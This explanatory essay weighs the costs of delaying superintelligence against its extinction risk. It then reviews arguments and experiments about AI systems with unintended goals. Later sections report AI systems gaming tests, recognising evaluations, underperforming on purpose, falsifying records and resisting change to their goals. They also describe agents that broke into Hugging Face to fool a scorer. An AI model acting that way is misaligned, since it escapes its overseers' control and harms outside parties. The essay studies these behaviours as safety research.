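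Bostrom also considers what happens if the death rate changes around the time the system arrives. If AI weapons or pandemics doubled it, more people would die during a pause, and the best pause for a system that exists today with a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If some medical breakthrough brought the death rate down to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. At half the discount rate, it would be almost 15 years. He thinks any sudden change is more likely to be for the worse.

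In a further version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk might be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers run a new test each time their work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom finds only small overall gains, of at most 3.6%, which he attributes partly to how weak he made the tests. He also assumes that systems can't deceive the tests. If a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well until it was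 over, repeated passes would make developers more confident even though the risk hadn't fallen.

### How soon rejuvenation would come

In all these models except the 60-year case, the yearly chance of dying falls to 0.07% on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom offers little support for this beyond the general claim that a superintelligence would be extremely good at medicine. When he discusses slightly weaker AI systems, he notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might design a drug quickly, but the drug would still take time to affect people's bodies.

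The superintelligence might also shorten the trials. The first Covid vaccines were authorised less than a year after the virus's genome was published, though many people in poor countries waited much longer for a dose. A trial could show within months that a treatment had cleared older patients' arteries. Finding out whether the same treatment causes cancer after 15 years would take far longer, unless the superintelligence understood the body well enough to make that check unnecessary.

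If the treatments reach people 20 years after the launch, little changes for someone who does not discount the future. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, the limit falls from 97% to 95%. The threshold for waiting hardly moves, because the same 20 years would follow a later launch, so each year of delay still deprives just as many people of their long lives.

At a discount rate of 3%, however, the lag lowers the limit from 44% to 21%. If the risk today is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, it also lengthens the best wait from about two and a half years to about ten. If rejuvenation never came and success brought only 60 years, the best wait would be about 11 years even without discounting.

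The benefit of launching now also depends on whether people could get the same treatments without a superintelligence. If ordinary researchers, using AI no stronger than today's, would find them in 25 years, launching now would save only the people who would have died in the meantime. Bostrom accepts this principle. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and that estimate is necessary to make a case for hurrying.

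Replying to a LessWrong comment about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, Bostrom agreed that progress there or in longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting longer for advanced AI worthwhile. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough. Yet hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and longevity research has been slow.

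### Objections to the sums

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A LessWrong commenter applied this to a case in which 97 of every 100 people, chosen at random, are killed so that the other three can live for 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy would be the same as under Bostrom's gamble, with its 97% chance that everyone dies. Nearly everyone would find the killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think it better than the gamble, because the survivors could have children.

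He replied that 97% is only the break-even point for life expectancy, and that the later models include factors this calculation leaves out. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. The first point is fair. But under the later models, launching is often optimal at a risk of around 20%, and killing one person in five to extend the lives of the rest would be monstrous too. The second point might excuse a bystander who fails to stop a launch, but it is a much weaker excuse for a company that launches knowing the odds.

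Another objection is that the models count years of life and leave out what people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He agreed that people's wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis.

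In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström predicts that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the suggestion absurd. He considers it paternalistic to override her choice for her own good, and wants most of the world's population to consent before anyone launches such an AI.

Häggström doesn't cite a survey, and people often reconsider after recoiling from a strange question. But Bostrom can't easily dismiss such answers, because his own figure for caution comes from research into how people value longer and shorter lives. If most people stuck to 1% after thinking it over, defending a model of their interests that supports launching at 20% would require a very good explanation of why they were wrong.

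Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only the interests of existing people count. Kulveit, more mildly, predicted that other people would quote the paper in this way, and Bostrom agreed that they might. Bostrom also told Kulveit that he would not claim to endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one view in a "moral parliament" and thinks it worth working out what each view implies. That is normal in philosophy, and the paper does say that it implies no particular policy. But its abstract states without qualification that developing superintelligence is not like Russian roulette, and a minister who read only that and the motto would take them as policy advice.

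Death is also the worst possible outcome in these models. Another commenter objected that a launch which nearly succeeded might leave people alive in permanent servitude, either to the AI or to whoever controlled it. Medicine that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could also prolong their servitude. If servitude is as bad as the good outcome is good, a 1% chance of it cancels a 1% chance of the good outcome, and the acceptable risk of death falls a little. If servitude is 50 times as bad, a 2% chance of it would cancel the whole benefit of launching.

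The harshest criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He compared the paper's moral premise to that of someone who wants to live and does not mind killing others to do so, and called it "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and not much to foreigners alive today. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. A third commenter doubted that most people care so much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly.

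Calling the person-affecting view "sociopathic" is unfair, since people can hold it out of concern for everyone alive. But Habryka is right that a lot depends on it. Bostrom originally planned to work out the best launch date for humanity's survival as well. He left that out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and says it may never get done.

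## The cost of delay and of extinction to future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published 23 years before his paper on timing, Bostrom estimated how many future lives humanity forgoes for every second it delays settling other stars. The number is enormous, but he still concluded that safety should come before speed.

### What a second of delay costs

The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that a planet-sized computer could draw enough power from each star to perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so computers across the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer a second. Bostrom also gives a smaller estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated person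 would be a person. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, in which case each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Delay loses far less than extinction would, though a utilitarian who considered only delay would want to speed up technology at almost any risk. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion, a year's delay would lose a billionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth 10 million years of delay, and Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one chance in 100 million.

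In 2003, Bostrom added that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh speed against safety. His 2026 paper develops this point.

The 10-million-year figure depends on counting a happy life in the distant future as fully as one today. If people discounted future lives at 3% a year, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify only four months of delay. The figure also depends on humanity becoming safe and staying safe. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) describes a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the astronomical value of reducing extinction risk. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add only five years. Anyone who relies on the 10-million-year figure therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to pass.

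### Whether the end has a date

Bostrom's argument about the cost of delay also assumes that humanity's future ends on a fixed date. Stars burn out regardless of what humanity does, so a civilisation that reaches them a year earlier has a year longer to use them. But if humanity dies out because of something it invents, faster progress brings the end forward too. Toby Ord works through both cases in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024).

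Suppose life gets better every year, scoring 1 this year, 2 next year and so on, and humanity dies out after ten years. The scores add up to 55. Now suppose a burst of progress puts people a year ahead, so they skip the year that scores 1. If humanity still dies out on the same date, people gain a final year that scores 11, and the total rises to 65. If extinction also comes a year sooner, no extra year replaces the one they skipped, and the total falls to 54.

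Ord advocates progress and does not claim that speeding it up is bad. He points out that historians have shown how progress improved people's lives, but that this evidence does not show whether it also brings humanity's end closer. Advocates might answer that we should speed up only the good parts. Ord is open to that, but if speeding up everything is harmful and speeding up some parts is helpful, then speeding up the remaining parts is even worse than speeding up everything, and those parts may include much of science and industry.

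On Ord's reasoning, launching advanced AI sooner would still be slightly better if the launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone whatever its date, and success led to a civilisation that lasted until the stars went out. But whether waiting can reduce that 10% risk matters far more.

### When humanity should launch

Damon Binder built a model in 2021 to find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The background risk, r, is here the yearly chance that something other than the launch wipes out humanity. As before, p is the transition risk and k is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it.

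The reasoning is the same as for people now alive, with extinction in place of ordinary death. A year of waiting gains kp and costs r(1 − p), so humanity should wait until the two are equal, which happens when

p = r / (k + r)

The credit for years lived during the wait drops out, because a few decades are a negligible part of such a long future.

Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, r, is 0.1%, and the risk from the transition to advanced AI falls at a rate, k, of 10% a year. Humanity should then launch when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. If that risk starts at 20%, the wait is 30 years, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. If r is 1% instead, the threshold is 9%, the wait is about eight years, and the chance of survival is 84%.

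With the same 20% risk and 10% progress, people now alive should wait less than four months on Bostrom's figures, or about 11 years with the actual death rate. The moral view accounts for the difference because it determines whether the harm of waiting a year is the deaths during that year or a 0.1% chance of losing every later generation.

The answer depends heavily on r, which nobody can measure well. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. If those were the only danger, Binder's rule would recommend waiting almost a century. Most of r must therefore come from things people do, such as building nuclear weapons or engineering viruses, and there is no long record of those to learn from. Overestimating r is the safer mistake. Waiting eight years when r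 is really 0.1% still leaves humanity a 90% chance of surviving, while waiting 30 years when r is really 1% leaves a 73% chance, which is worse than launching at once.

Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that feared a nuclear attack would use a larger r and launch at a higher risk. He worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but still too dangerous for everyone else. This could happen if a more careful developer would otherwise have launched first. The technique would do no harm if the government was going to launch anyway as soon as the risk fell to its own threshold.

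The other weak point is k. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that anyone knows how productive safety research is. In its model, a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without further safety work, the final system would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months with all of a company's computers, and the schedule allows 30. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises.

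Gan's results are encouraging if safety research is productive enough. A company could do safety work first and catch up later using a smaller share of its computers, because its stock of computers keeps growing. If that stock doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and the rest can keep working on safety. In one version, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services. These results come from a scenario, however, and depend on a guess about how productive safety research is.

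### Hurrying through the dangerous years

Binder's examples hold the background risk constant. If better technology would eventually lower it, someone who cares only about the long run may have a reason to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his argument, faster growth would raise the risk at first but shorten the dangerous period. He later developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell.

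In the simplest model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is the sum of each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years humanity spends at that level. Suppose humanity needs another century of technological progress to become safe, and faces a 0.1% risk each year until then. It has about a 90% chance of surviving. If it makes the same progress in 50 years, the chance is 95%. If it stops halfway, it faces the 0.1% risk every year indefinitely, and has even odds of dying out within about 700 years.

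In the model, the more dangerous a period is, the more humanity gains by spending less time in it, provided that moving faster does not make the danger peak higher. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected the reverse, that this reasoning fails if the danger peaks high enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might eventually fall. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay for safety. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. In the model, a society that balances safety and consumption sensibly has some chance of surviving for good if γ is above 1. Otherwise catastrophe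 is eventually certain. The risk rises and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for inequality and pollution.

They simulate this with a γ of 1.5 and an annual risk that is 0.1% now and peaks in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap that moved all technology forward by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a huge benefit by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*, but small compared with the risks that many people see in AI. If the leap came from rushing advanced AI, and the rush added much more than one percentage point to the transition risk, humanity would be worse off. If the background risk were ten times higher, the same leap could justify about ten points of added transition risk.

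The result also requires all technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures do not, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. Rushing AI may be closer to this example than to a general speedup, unless alignment research accelerates just as much.

The argument also doesn't carry over easily to risks that come from developing a technology rather than having it. If each new AI system carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, speed makes no difference to the total risk. If doubling the speed of development quadruples the yearly risk, humanity spends half as long in danger but the total risk still doubles. This second case seems plausible for AI, since researchers need time to study one system before they build a stronger one. Good policy can offset some of the added risk once society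 has started spending on safety.

Even for risks that come from having a technology, wealth makes people safer only if whoever controls the money wants to spend it on safety. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that countries may pay for dangerous weapons however rich they are, because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the curve describes an economy that humans still control. A superintelligence that took control would end the process that was supposed to make people safer.

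Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge most of these limits. They write that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, and that anyone who shares Andreessen's apparent dislike of strict AI rules needs other reasons for it. The abstract of a newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), says that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Their argument is a good one against stopping all technology. It supports racing to superintelligence only if AI would reduce other risks by more than racing would increase the risk from AI itself.

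### How much risk prosperity could justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses γ to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for wealth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. They should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ≤ growth rate / extinction risk

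where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10. As people get richer the left side rises, and when it reaches 10 they should stop.

If γ is 1, it rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the right side is only 5 and people should switch AI off immediately, even if γ is 1.

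Jones's second model has a single launch with a single risk. It gives these limits on the risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a γ of 2, even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit, because money can add only so much to a life, but longer lives raise it a great deal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, which they take from the middle of the economic estimates. With that value, Jones's formula for growth alone gives a limit of about 10%. A modest difference in γ could therefore move someone from rejecting a 10% gamble to just about accepting it.

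The calculations behind these limits discount the future. When Jones gives future generations nearly full weight, the limit falls towards zero if AI brings only infinite wealth, much as Bostrom would expect, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate. Longer lives mean more people alive throughout every later century, which adds a vast number of years of life.

This second result assumes a choice between launching now and never, so it is a weaker case for launching than it seems. Jones gives a simpler example in which success doubles both the length of life and the population, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk to achieve it. Suppose she could instead wait ten years while researchers reduced the risk to 20%. She would lose ten years of the larger population, but her chance of having it at all, perhaps for millions of years, would rise from 50% to 80%. Jones agrees that it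 may be best to wait as long as the risk can still be reduced. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model, and a correction in August 2025 found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### If AIs took humanity's place

Most of these calculations treat extinction by AI like extinction by asteroid. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects that an asteroid would leave nobody behind, while a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would leave AIs, perhaps in enormous numbers. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, regardless of whose it is. On this view, if the AIs were conscious and had good lives, the overall loss from human extinction might be fairly small.

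Barnett reaches a conclusion close to that of the e/acc founders without relying on their arguments from physics. He thinks the long-run arguments for and against speed are weak, so the decision should rest on the benefits to people alive today. In his view, those benefits favour building AI sooner, with adequate safety measures.

He is right that the loss might be smaller than Bostrom's calculation implies. But suppose that a future under AIs that had seized control would be worth 90% as much as one shaped by humans. On Bostrom's scale, one percentage point of takeover risk would still be as bad as a million years of delay. For that risk to be no worse than a ten-year delay, the two futures would have to be equal in value to within about one part in a million.

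Barnett could answer that nobody knows which future would be better, so the difference might be close to zero on average. Many people would object that AIs may not be conscious. Barnett sees no good reason to assume they won't be, and his opponents cannot rule out AI consciousness. They might add that humans care about morality, but he replies that humans also run factory farms.

However, whether AIs are conscious is a separate matter from whether they want good things. A conscious superintelligence that cared about something other than wellbeing might fill a galaxy with machines that feel nothing, while an unconscious one built to care about wellbeing might fill it with happy people. Barnett's argument needs AIs that would create good lives, for themselves or for others, and there is little reason to expect that of an AI that had escaped its makers' control. A large population of AIs also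 doesn't require human extinction. People who kept control could create as many AIs as they liked, and could first try to find out which kinds have lives worth living.

Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict how today's choices will affect the world millions of years from now. If their effects fade, it makes sense to concentrate on the next few decades. This doubt is reasonable for most policies, but human extinction would be permanent. It is harder to say whether the values of the AIs that replaced us would also last.

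## Unknown goals in advanced AI

Every calculation about delay needs a figure for the transition risk. People who put it high usually think that developers could build a superintelligence without knowing what it was trying to achieve. Their argument goes like this:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and meets no interference.
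3. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.
4. A very capable system may therefore have a goal that nobody chose, and a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it.

A goal here is whatever a system reliably steers towards. In this sense a chess program has the goal of checkmate, though it presumably has no feelings.

### Intelligence without wisdom

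In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. These skills can serve opposing goals, just as an investigator's skill at catching tax cheats would also help her cheat.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not notice that calculating digits of pi for ever is pointless, because noticing this may not be part of intelligence in his sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Monday. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, even if there are moral truths that would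 motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system might plan very well without understanding them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely each kind is. It is a reason not to assume that intelligence would make a superintelligence kind, but developers might still find it easy to build a kind one. In 2012 Bostrom thought that a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Developers have since trained their most capable systems on human writing, and those systems can discuss human welfare at length, but it is less clear how they would act on it if they had the power.

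### Survival and resources as means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In his version, the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom lists five things that help with most goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming smarter, having better technology and acquiring resources.

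The system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would stop calculating them if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but people might interfere with those computers. Bostrom adds in a footnote that people are also physical resources. The system could work all this out without fearing death or disliking anyone.

A modest goal may do little to limit an AI's use of resources. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, and then to check its checks. But it would do this only if the extra checking didn't conflict with anything else it cared about, so a system that also aimed to use few resources would have a reason to stop.

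Something can also be useful without being worth taking. Nearly everyone could use another million pounds but doesn't rob banks, because they would probably get caught and they care about other things. Bostrom accepts that a system might not find expansion worthwhile without technology that makes it easy, and that rivals of similar strength would complicate matters. Instrumental convergence is therefore most worrying in a system that could take what it wanted at little risk, and nobody has yet been able to test such a system.

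### What a training score leaves out

To train a model, developers score its responses and adjust the billions of numbers inside it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose one model gives honest answers because it aims to inform people, while another aims for high scores and has learned that honest answers get them. Both get the same scores, so developers can't use the scores to tell them apart. The two models would behave differently only when a lie would score better.

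Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to get to the coin. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to head for the end of the level rather than the coin, and no one could have discovered this from its training scores.

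Researchers at OpenAI tried to measure whether a model was learning to please whoever grades it. They used versions of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, saved at several points during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader who liked a certain feature of coding style and another authority who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference over the other authority's. This preference about coding style is harmless, but the result is some evidence that training can teach a model to care about the grading as well as the task.

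### From an unknown goal to near-certain doom

The argument so far is only that a capable system *may* have a goal that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to their book, they argue that if developers train future AIs roughly as they train current ones, the AIs will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

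People who warn that advanced AI could have unknown goals draw their main analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar supplied energy. People now satisfy that taste with calorie-free sweeteners, and many choose not to have children. A trained AI might similarly end up pursuing things that went along with high scores during training but later no longer matched what its developers intended.

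The analogy with evolution makes it plausible that an AI could have strange goals, but developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, notice a problem and retrain the model to address it. Evolution also did not fail completely, since most parents still love their children.

The conclusion that doom is nearly certain requires several further premises. The AI has to pursue its goal consistently over a long period, rather than act on a mix of conflicting habits. Its goal has to be incompatible with human survival. It has to be strong enough to defeat everyone else, including other AI systems. And nobody can have found and fixed the problem in a weaker system beforehand.

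Counting the premise that training produces the wrong goal, the argument has five premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of doom is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. To reach 95%, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to be about 99% sure of each premise.

They could fairly reply that multiplying the probabilities of the steps can mislead. The premises support one another, since an AI strong enough to defeat everyone is probably also good at pursuing a goal consistently. People who assign a probability to each step often forget this. There may also be other routes to the same disaster. Still, anyone almost certain of doom should be able to explain why each step is so hard to avoid.

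The premise about leaving no room for people seems especially doubtful. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could spare the planet at very little cost. If it cared nothing at all about people, even that cost would be a reason not to bother. But if it cared about them slightly, it might leave them alone. (It might also keep a few of them in a zoo, which would still be an existential catastrophe.)

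In response to the hope of fixing the problem first, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous in ways its weaker predecessors were not, and that nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. The most important disagreement in the argument is probably over how much developers can learn about a stronger system from a weaker one.

### Counting goals and predicting from first principles

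Some people defend the premise about wrong goals with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a version in which a superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with our survival. On this view, we should expect to die unless we have a good reason to think that training will produce one of the compatible goals.

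Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn anything useful. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in a set of photographs and then receives 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, or about 10³⁰, and only one is entirely correct. Counting would suggest that the network would almost certainly fail, yet good networks label nearly all such photographs correctly. Training does not pick a solution at random, so the number of bad solutions is very weak evidence of how likely they are.

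This is a strong objection to relying on counting alone. But researchers spent decades learning to make networks work on new photographs, and they could check their progress by showing the networks more photographs. Nobody can check in the same way how a superintelligence would behave once it could overpower its developers. The skills that the AI learned in the coin game also carried over to new levels, but its goal did not. So Belrose and Pope are right that counting cannot establish that the risk is high, but showing that the risk is low requires positive evidence about which goals training favours.

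Amodei makes a broader complaint about this style of argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026. He thinks neat stories from first principles are bad at predicting real AI systems. According to the summary by Cognitive Notes (2026), he expects AI to have something more like personas than a single-minded drive for power, and believes people learn about its risks by building and testing it. He is still no optimist. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

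The history of AI partly supports him. The most capable systems are chatbots and agents that can imitate many kinds of human character, and they hardly resemble the pi calculator. But developers' own experiments show that AI systems also surprise the people who build them. If AI behaviour is hard to predict, that is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as confident predictions of doom.

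*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* adds that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory. They can reply that nobody can safely test the end of the world, but the earlier steps in their argument are easier to test. If training often gives models unwanted tendencies, or if models behave differently when they think someone is checking, researchers should be able to see this in existing systems.

### Bad lessons from narrow training

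In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about other things. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the team got such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

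Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model seemed to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give a user insecure code, and then to have acted like that character in other contexts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. After training a model on insecure code, they fully suppressed the misalignment by training the model further on 200 harmless examples.

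Both sides can find support in these results. Nobody set out to train a model that praises dictators, so training can clearly have broad effects that its designers did not intend. But the model behaved like a villain from human fiction, which is closer to the personas Amodei describes than to an alien with a secret plan, and the researchers fixed it easily.

Mixing harmless examples into the training data may be a less complete fix than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 then passed the standard tests, whatever the share of insecure code. But it misbehaved when its instructions resembled a coding task, and did so more often when that share had been larger. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved more in coding contexts.

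Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirms it in GPT-4o but finds it uncommon in open models, which anyone can download. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, found that training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of models from all four families tested. Nadaf's own smaller model gave more misaligned answers after training on the "educational" version of the code than on the insecure one, although a finer measurement found a small effect in the expected direction.

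Such narrow training is also unusual. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that it is an unrealistic stand-in for the full training process. Wang and colleagues studied a more realistic case, models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

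### When models recognise a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces this to a stretch of training meant to improve the model's abilities, which came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

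A model can recognise a test without having a bad goal. In many of the alignment tests, bad behaviour became more common or stayed about as common as before, but the researchers found no sign of the villainous personas from the insecure-code experiments. Test results are still harder to interpret when the model recognises the tests.

Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to have the goals they intended or a harmful hidden goal. A system with the intended goals passes a test 99% of the time. If a harmful system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a harmful goal from 50% to 17%. If the harmful system can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 49%.

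OpenAI cannot yet tell whether later training improved its o3 model or taught it not to write down its thoughts about graders and oversight. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, the training cut bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In another test, of whether o3 would deliberately underperform, bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

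The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Transformer reported in September 2026 that Astra was remarkably good at recognising tests and much harder to monitor than earlier models.

Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests caught this problem before public release, but the results also suggest that good behaviour in one model does not guarantee good behaviour in the next.

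### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) on computer-security problems. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

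Perhaps 30 to 40% of the test problems were impossible to solve in the required way. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. They also misunderstood the scoring, because OpenAI was not using the kind of check they were trying to get round.

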